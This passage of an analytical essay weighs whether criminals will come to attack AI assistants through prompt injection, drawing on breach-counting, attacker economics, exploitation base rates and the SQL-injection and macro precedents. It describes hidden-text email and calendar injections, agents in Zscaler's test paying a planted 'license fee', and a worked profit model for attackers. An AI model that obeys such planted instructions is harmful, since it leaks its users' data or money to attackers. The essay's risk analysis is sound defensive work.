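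Security firms that investigate breaches must also choose what to count. Salesloft hired Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, to help investigate the Drift theft. Mandiant could reasonably count the theft in an annual total as one investigation or as more than 700 affected organisations. If it counts organisations, a single case like this could dominate one year's figures and make the next year look like an improvement.

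Many compromises never reach any of these lists. The number that becomes public depends on several steps:

published cases = compromises × share noticed × share traced to an assistant × share made public

Suppose attackers compromise 1,000 assistants in a year. If the owners notice 20% of these compromises, trace half of those to the assistant and make a quarter of the traced cases public, 25 cases become known. If better monitoring raises the share noticed to 40%, the number of known cases doubles to 50, even though attackers compromised no more assistants than before.

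When logging is poor, owners notice fewer attacks and can explain fewer of them. Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) describes the security firm Permiso's investigation of stolen Amazon cloud accounts that criminals had used to run AI models. None of the affected customers had switched on full logging, and the default logs left out the prompts and the models' answers, so the customers could not see what the criminals had been doing.

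Permiso then leaked one of its own keys on purpose, with logging switched on. Someone took the key within minutes, and over two days Permiso recorded more than 75,000 successful requests, almost all for sexual chat. This was misuse of stolen computing power rather than an attack on an assistant, but missing logs would be an even bigger problem after a prompt injection. In Ana's case, the mail server would show that her assistant had forwarded the lawyer's letter. Without a log of the text the model had read, she might conclude that she had asked it to do so by mistake.

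Companies that hold other people's data can miss thefts too. All three providers whose data leaked in Dragos's experiment were unaware of it until Dragos told them, according to Under30CEO. If surveyed before then, they would have honestly reported no leak.

Gaps in disclosure rules also keep some cases from becoming public. Data breach laws generally require a company to tell people when it has lost their personal data, but they are less likely to apply when an attacker steals a publishing token or puts unwanted software on a programmer's computer. Even a company that has to report a breach may not have to say publicly that an assistant was involved. Cline could hardly have kept its case secret, because Khan had published the weakness and anyone could inspect the altered release.

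The Nx thefts were unusually easy to count for a similar reason. The malware posted stolen credentials on GitHub in repositories with a recognisable name, so researchers could search for them. A thief who quietly copied mail from connected inboxes would leave no such public record, so the thefts that are easiest to count may not be typical.

Press attention, however, raises the totals. An ordinary token theft is more likely to make the news, and to enter a database of AI incidents, when the stolen tokens belong to an AI agent. As interest in AI grows, reporters and researchers will probably use the AI label for more incidents that they would once have called supply-chain attacks. Undercounting and relabelling don't offset each other predictably, so a rise in published cases could reflect more attacks, better detection or a change in labelling.

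Bait avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on a victim noticing anything. The security company Tracebit has released a free tool that puts fake credentials into the automated jobs that build software and raises an alarm if anyone uses them. According to tl;dr sec, it worked in a test against the campaign that hit LiteLLM. Researchers could do the same with assistants by connecting them to thousands of test mailboxes, putting a unique key in each and counting the keys strangers used each month. That would measure thefts directly, although attackers who choose their victims would have little reason to pick a test mailbox.

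## Why attackers do or do not use these weaknesses

The last premise of the forecast is that attackers choose the methods that gain them the most. Attacks on assistants will become routine only if they pay better than phishing and password theft, which criminals already know how to do.

### When an attack pays

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, gives the basic condition for anyone who attacks for money: the average gain must exceed the cost. The average includes all the attempts that fail, and the cost includes finding suitable victims and turning stolen access into cash. For a single campaign,

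profit = people reached × success rate × earnings per success − cost

Suppose a criminal can email a million people for $500. In an ordinary phishing campaign, one recipient in 10,000 gives away something worth $50 to the criminal. The email could instead contain a hidden instruction for an assistant to forward valuable data. Assume that 3% of recipients have connected an assistant to their mailbox, about the share of US adults estimated earlier. Filters, approval requests and the models themselves stop most of the thefts, so the instruction works on 0.5% of these assistants. Each theft earns only $10, because the criminal still has to find a use for the stolen data. A tool for writing the hidden text costs $150. All these numbers are assumptions, although criminals do advertise such tools for about $150 a month.

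| | Phishing only | Hidden instruction only | Both in one email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| Earnings | $5,000 | $1,500 | $6,500 |
| Cost | $500 | $650 | $650 |
| Profit | $4,500 | $850 | $5,850 |

The hidden instruction is profitable on its own, but a criminal who had to choose between the two would still send the phishing email. The instruction would have to earn about 3.4 times as much to match the email, which would happen if 10% of recipients connected an assistant or if each theft earned $34.

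The success rate is the least certain number. If the criminal tested the text beforehand and it worked on 5% of connected assistants, the hidden instruction alone would earn $14,350, far more than phishing. Criminals have mostly not switched, so real assistants may stop more attacks than a 5% success rate implies, stolen mail may be worth less than $10, or few criminals may have tried.

The third column matters more in the short run. A criminal who is already sending a phishing email can add the hidden text for $150 and earn another $1,500, so adding it is profitable long before the hidden text could compete as an attack by itself. The phishing campaign that Barracuda described in October, with one message for the reader and another for the assistant, fits this reasoning. The main risk is that the hidden text makes the email easier to detect. If it caused filters to block a further fifth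 or so of the emails, the criminal would earn more by leaving it out.

### Turning access into money

Herley thinks people greatly overestimate how much a successful break-in earns. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with a stolen bank password needs a "money mule", someone who receives the transfer and sends the money on in a form that can't be reversed. A mule is useful only once or twice, so the supply of mules limits the business more than the supply of passwords does. Infected computers sold for about $100 to $180 per thousand.

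These figures are old. Herley mentions ransomware only as a possible strategy that works best on people without good backups, but it has since become a large criminal business. Access that earns attackers little today can therefore become valuable when someone finds a better way to make money from it.

Most thieves would have no use for the lawyer's letter stolen from Ana's mailbox unless they found a buyer or blackmailed her. They could immediately use a cloud key or a token that lets them publish software. This helps explain why the attackers who reached real victims mostly went after tokens and keys.

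A thief could avoid this trouble by targeting an assistant that can make payments. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the security firm Zscaler found a website offering a fake Python library. The attackers had filled the page with search terms so that developers, or their agents, would find it. In hidden text, they told agents to pay a "license fee" of 0.0012 ether, a few dollars in cryptocurrency, and supplied the code for the transfer. Zscaler suspects that they kept the amount small to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts.

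Zscaler tested the page on an agent using each of 26 models. The agent paid when it used any of four models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Google's Gemini family. The attackers' real wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the page requested. So the attackers had a way to collect money, but there is no sign that any stranger's agent paid them. At $3 each, they would need 1,500 payments to match the phishing profit in the example.

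Some attackers don't need a profit. Herley sets aside people who want only to embarrass someone or deface a website, since they succeed as soon as they get in. The person who tampered with Amazon Q claimed such a motive. A spy agency may also spend months on a single mailbox. Such attackers can do serious harm, but an agency with a short list of targets won't make attacks routine for everyone else.

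### Finding the right victims

Herley distinguishes attacks that scale from those that don't. In a scalable attack, such as spam, reaching twice as many people costs hardly any more. *Plight of the Targeted Attacker* (Roitzsch, 2010) gives the example of a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, an attacker with the same budget could have reached 386 people by spending an hour on each at the minimum wage.

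A hidden instruction works only if the assistant that reads it has the right tools and access to something worth stealing. This limits how well the attack scales, even though a web page costs the same whether one assistant reads it or a million do. An attacker who can't profit from attacking everyone has to guess which users are suitable targets.

Herley shows how hard it can be to pick out suitable victims. Suppose a share d of people are suitable and a share T of attacks must succeed. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is roughly T/d times as common among suitable people as among everyone else. If one person in 1,000 is suitable and one attack in 20 must succeed, the sign has to be 50 times as common. Outsiders usually can't see which connectors someone has switched on, so it is hard to think of such a sign for mailboxes.

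Attackers can easily find public bots and try attacks on them directly. Cline's bot sorted bug reports on a public project, and Meta's support bot answered Instagram users. This easy access may be why the two known attacks that got in by manipulating a model were on public bots and not on inboxes.

### Most weaknesses go unused

Researchers keep showing that assistants are easy to exploit, yet few people seem to have been harmed. Computer security has long had a similar puzzle. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) examines why most internet users come to no harm in a given year despite their bad security habits. For example, an attacker who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally guess a bank password, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the passwords are worth. Many attacks would lose money overall, even when some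 of the possible victims would be very profitable.

The records on software flaws fit their argument. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, a study of 237,687 published flaws, found evidence that attackers had used only about 6% of them. *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS* (Mertens, 2026) gives a similar range of 5 to 7%. Even the flaws attackers do use rarely affect many organisations. Half of them never affected more than one organisation in 5,000, and fewer than 5% affected more than one in ten.

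VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, has more recent figures. Its report *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) compares the number of flaws newly found to be exploited in each half-year with the number newly published. That ratio fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. It isn't comparable with the 6%, which covers a flaw's whole history. The ratio fell without any decline in attacks. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws newly found to be exploited rose by 10% from the previous six months, while the number published rose by 45%. Researchers can evidently find weaknesses much faster than criminals start using them.

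Of the 495 flaws that attackers were newly found to be using in that half-year, 28 were in AI products. Garrity describes attacks on LangFlow, software for building AI applications, in which the attackers stole credentials, installed cryptocurrency-mining programs and tried to reach other machines. They could have done most of this on any poorly protected server. These attacks are a sign of interest in AI products, but not of interest in manipulating models.

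These base rates are a good reason to doubt that criminals will use any particular attack demonstrated on AI assistants. They are much weaker evidence about prompt injection as a whole, which has many variants. In August 2025, Johann Rehberger set out to publish one report a day on weaknesses in AI tools (Willison, 2025, *The Summer of Johann*). If criminals independently had a 6% chance of using each of 31 such reports, the chance that they would use at least one would be about 85%.

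But the 6% may be too high for assistants. Cyentia found that 38% of current exploitation attempts target flaws published more than ten years ago. Attackers can still use these flaws because many owners never update their software. Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak protected every customer at once, so no old copies of Copilot remained for criminals to attack. Assistants that people install and run themselves don't have this advantage.

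### A decade of attacks that criminals did not need

The closest precedent in AI research, adversarial examples, is less worrying. These are inputs that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that a machine-learning model misjudges them. Researchers usually find the alterations with gradients, which measure how much each small change to an input would affect the model's output. They have published thousands of papers on such weaknesses.

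In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for criminals who use these methods. They searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident that stemmed from an adversarial example. They then studied data from a security company's phishing detector, which uses a deep-learning model. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 web pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small group of the rest by hand and found tricks that phishers had known for decades.

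Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied on what they already knew about phishing. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so the number of queries alone doesn't measure how much time each attack took. They conclude that attackers choose the easiest method that works, although they admit they can't yet prove that no real attacker uses gradients.

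In 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated the point for network intrusion detection systems, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues' paper and doesn't report a new search. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) raises the possibility that attackers make random changes and keep those that work best, without using gradients. This would leave no trace of a research method.

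The phishers in the 2022 data got past a machine-learning system, or at least confused it, without needing a sophisticated attack. The same may happen with assistants. Attackers won't bother with an automated search if a copied phrase works. Many criminals will go back to fooling people if only an automated search works.

Prompt injection is more attractive to criminals than adversarial examples because anyone who can write a sentence can try it, and because it can bring a bigger reward. An adversarial example usually helps an attacker get past a filter, after which the attacker still has to deceive someone or break into something. A hijacked assistant may already have access to the data the attacker wants.

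### Cheaper attacks and many identical targets

Attackers have some new advantages that older base rates don't reflect. Many assistants run on the same few models, so one text may work on many of them. In Gray Swan's competition, one template succeeded on nine models. But Herley points out that an attack on millions of people is hard to hide and alerts both defenders and competing criminals. A company that runs an assistant can then train its model against the text or block it for everyone.

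AI also makes attacks easier to write and test. Google thinks attackers weigh effort against benefits, and that they used to see planted instructions as exotic and difficult. The fake library page that Zscaler found had unusually detailed comments in its code, which suggests an AI system wrote at least part of it.

The computing costs very little. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes a reseller that offers access to models at about ten cents per million tokens. The automated search by Nasr and colleagues used at most 800 queries per test case. If each query took 5,000 tokens, 800 queries would use 4 million tokens and cost 40 cents at that price. Criminals can also bill their usage to the owners of stolen API keys. The seller of a hacking tool called MONST3R-AI tells buyers to load it with stolen keys to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google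 models.

But criminals can use the same cheap models to write phishing emails. *Notes from Underground*, a report by the email security company Proofpoint, says that they already do so widely, which lets them run larger, faster and more varied campaigns. In the worked example, even a free tool for writing hidden instructions would raise the attack's profit only from $850 to $1,000, still far less than phishing earns. Criminals will switch only if the earnings change, and those depend on how many people connect assistants, how often the attack works, and what the assistants can reach.

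Phishing also still works. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (2025) examined messages that employees at five companies had reported over ten months. All of them had passed every layer of security. Criminals have turned to AI systems more slowly than many security leaders expected, and Proofpoint's researchers speculate that this is because deceiving people is still highly effective.

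### Injection tools for sale

The August 2026 reports that criminals were building tools for indirect prompt injection came from Proofpoint's research. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) covered that research on 30 July. Proofpoint found subscriptions on closed criminal forums, starting at about $150 a month, for tools that plant instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages.

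The email tool adds white text on a white background, as in Ana's case. The calendar tool hides the instruction in what looks like a meeting agenda. In Proofpoint's example, the invitation appeared in the victim's calendar without the victim accepting it. It contained an instruction for the assistant to upload data to the attacker and then delete the instruction. Another tool puts instructions in advertisements, for instance in an image's description, which a browser doesn't normally display.

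Some attempts are crude. One PDF contained an instruction to send all spreadsheet files to an email address, but the instruction was in a part of the file that an assistant may never process. However, Proofpoint checked the PDF with VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus programs on a file, and none flagged it. Apart from the instruction, the file contained nothing malicious.

Proofpoint describes the techniques as experimental and had not seen criminals use this sort of hidden text regularly or on a large scale, but it expects organisations to encounter them soon. Proofpoint sells email protection, so it has an interest in this prediction, but its account is more believable because it also published evidence that such attacks were not yet widespread.

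An advertisement shows only that someone hopes to find buyers. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, warns that independent evidence of what criminal AI tools can do is often limited. The number of paying customers would be more informative. A breach of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals, exposed about 19,000 users, but there is no comparable figure for the injection tools.

The security company Bitsight followed 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026, and Help Net Security reports that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP rose by 67%, while mentions of phishing fell by 8.5%. However, the 67% figure combines three subjects, and criminals who discuss AI agents may want to use them rather than attack them. The most popular AI topic was still jailbreaking, or getting a model to ignore its safety rules, which is misuse as defined here.

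The same article describes a campaign called FakeGit, which spread malware through about 7,600 fraudulent GitHub repositories. More than 800 of them posed as skills or MCP servers for AI agents. Criminals can already profit from the popularity of agents this way, by persuading people to install malware, without manipulating a model.

### SQL injection took ten years to pay

A well-known weakness can go a long time without mass use, as SQL injection did. The security researcher Jeff Forristal described it in the hacker magazine Phrack on 25 December 1998, according to Invicti, a web security software company.

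eWeek's *An Unpleasant Anniversary* (2009) reports how attacks grew a decade later. IBM's security researchers recorded 5,000 SQL injection events a day in May 2008 and 600,000 a day in the summer of 2009, a 120-fold increase in little more than a year. Each event was an attempt, and a single automated tool could produce thousands. The Pwnie Awards, an annual security prize, noted that such tools had reportedly compromised more than half a million websites.

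Tom Cross of IBM explained that criminals had found a way to make money from SQL injection on a broad scale. They used it to add hidden code to ordinary websites, and the code sent visitors to a page that tried to infect their computers. This made almost any vulnerable website with visitors worth attacking, even if its database held nothing valuable.

The number of newly found SQL injection flaws was already falling in early 2009, while attacks were still rising. As with the better defaults David C describes, the improvement took years to reach the websites people were using. The Open Web Application Security Project still ranked injection first in the 2013 edition of its well-known list of web security risks.

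Someone looking only at the first nine years of SQL injection could have concluded that criminals weren't very interested in it. Prompt injection has been known only since 2022, so the small number of victims so far is weak evidence about how common attacks will be in the 2030s. But IBM's figures don't imply that every weakness will have a delayed surge in attacks, and most of the flaws in Cyentia's study never had one.

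### Office macros paid on the second attempt

A macro is a small program stored in a document. It can automate repetitive office work, but it can also contain a virus. Concept, the first macro virus to spread widely through Microsoft Word documents, appeared in 1995. In March 1999 the Melissa virus emailed itself to the first 50 addresses in each victim's address book and overloaded companies' mail systems. Its author became notorious and was sentenced to prison, but made no money from the victims.

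Microsoft then made macros harder to run without the user's permission, and macro viruses became much less common in the early 2000s. In about 2014 criminals began using macros again, this time for profit. They emailed fake invoices and asked the reader to click a button that enabled the document's macros. The macros installed software that stole bank logins, and in later attacks they installed ransomware. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros by default in files from the internet, and many criminals switched to other kinds of attachment.

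| | SQL injection | Office macros |
|---|---|---|
| Early public case | December 1998 | 1995 |
| Mass use | 2008 to 2009 | Late 1990s, then for profit from about 2014 |
| How it paid | Sent websites' visitors to malware | Installed banking malware and ransomware |
| What reduced it | Safer ways to write database queries, then better defaults | Limits on running macros, then a default block in 2022 |

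### Which history fits assistants

For assistants that people use at work or at home, macros are the better comparison. In both cases, the attack comes in a document or email from a stranger and abuses a feature that the user wants. A few companies control the default settings, so they can protect most users with a single update. The history of macros suggests that attacks on these assistants could become common, decline when vendors tighten the defaults, and return when criminals find a better way to make money from them.

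Attacks on assistants differ from macro attacks in two ways. A macro does exactly what its author wrote every time it runs, but a model may not follow a planted instruction, so criminals can't rely on assistants as much. Microsoft could also block macros from strangers with little disruption because most people never need them, whereas the vendor of Ana's assistant can't simply block mail from strangers.

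SQL injection is a better guide to attacks on the bots that companies build for themselves, such as the one that sorted Cline's bug reports. Each company connects a model to its own tools in its own way, just as each website's programmers wrote their own database commands. Vendors can improve the model for everyone, but they can't correct the permissions that every company gives its bot. Attackers can also search for publicly accessible bots and test attacks on them automatically, which is how SQL injection spread. However, bots have no equivalent of the parameterised query, the standard fix for SQL injection.

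Adversarial examples are the best comparison if models continue to improve. If hijacking an assistant takes a clever search and a lot of patience, criminals will probably leave it to researchers and spies and keep using simpler frauds, such as fake invoices. Criminals become more likely to attack assistants as these gain the power to make payments, because even a low success rate can be profitable when each success is worth a lot.
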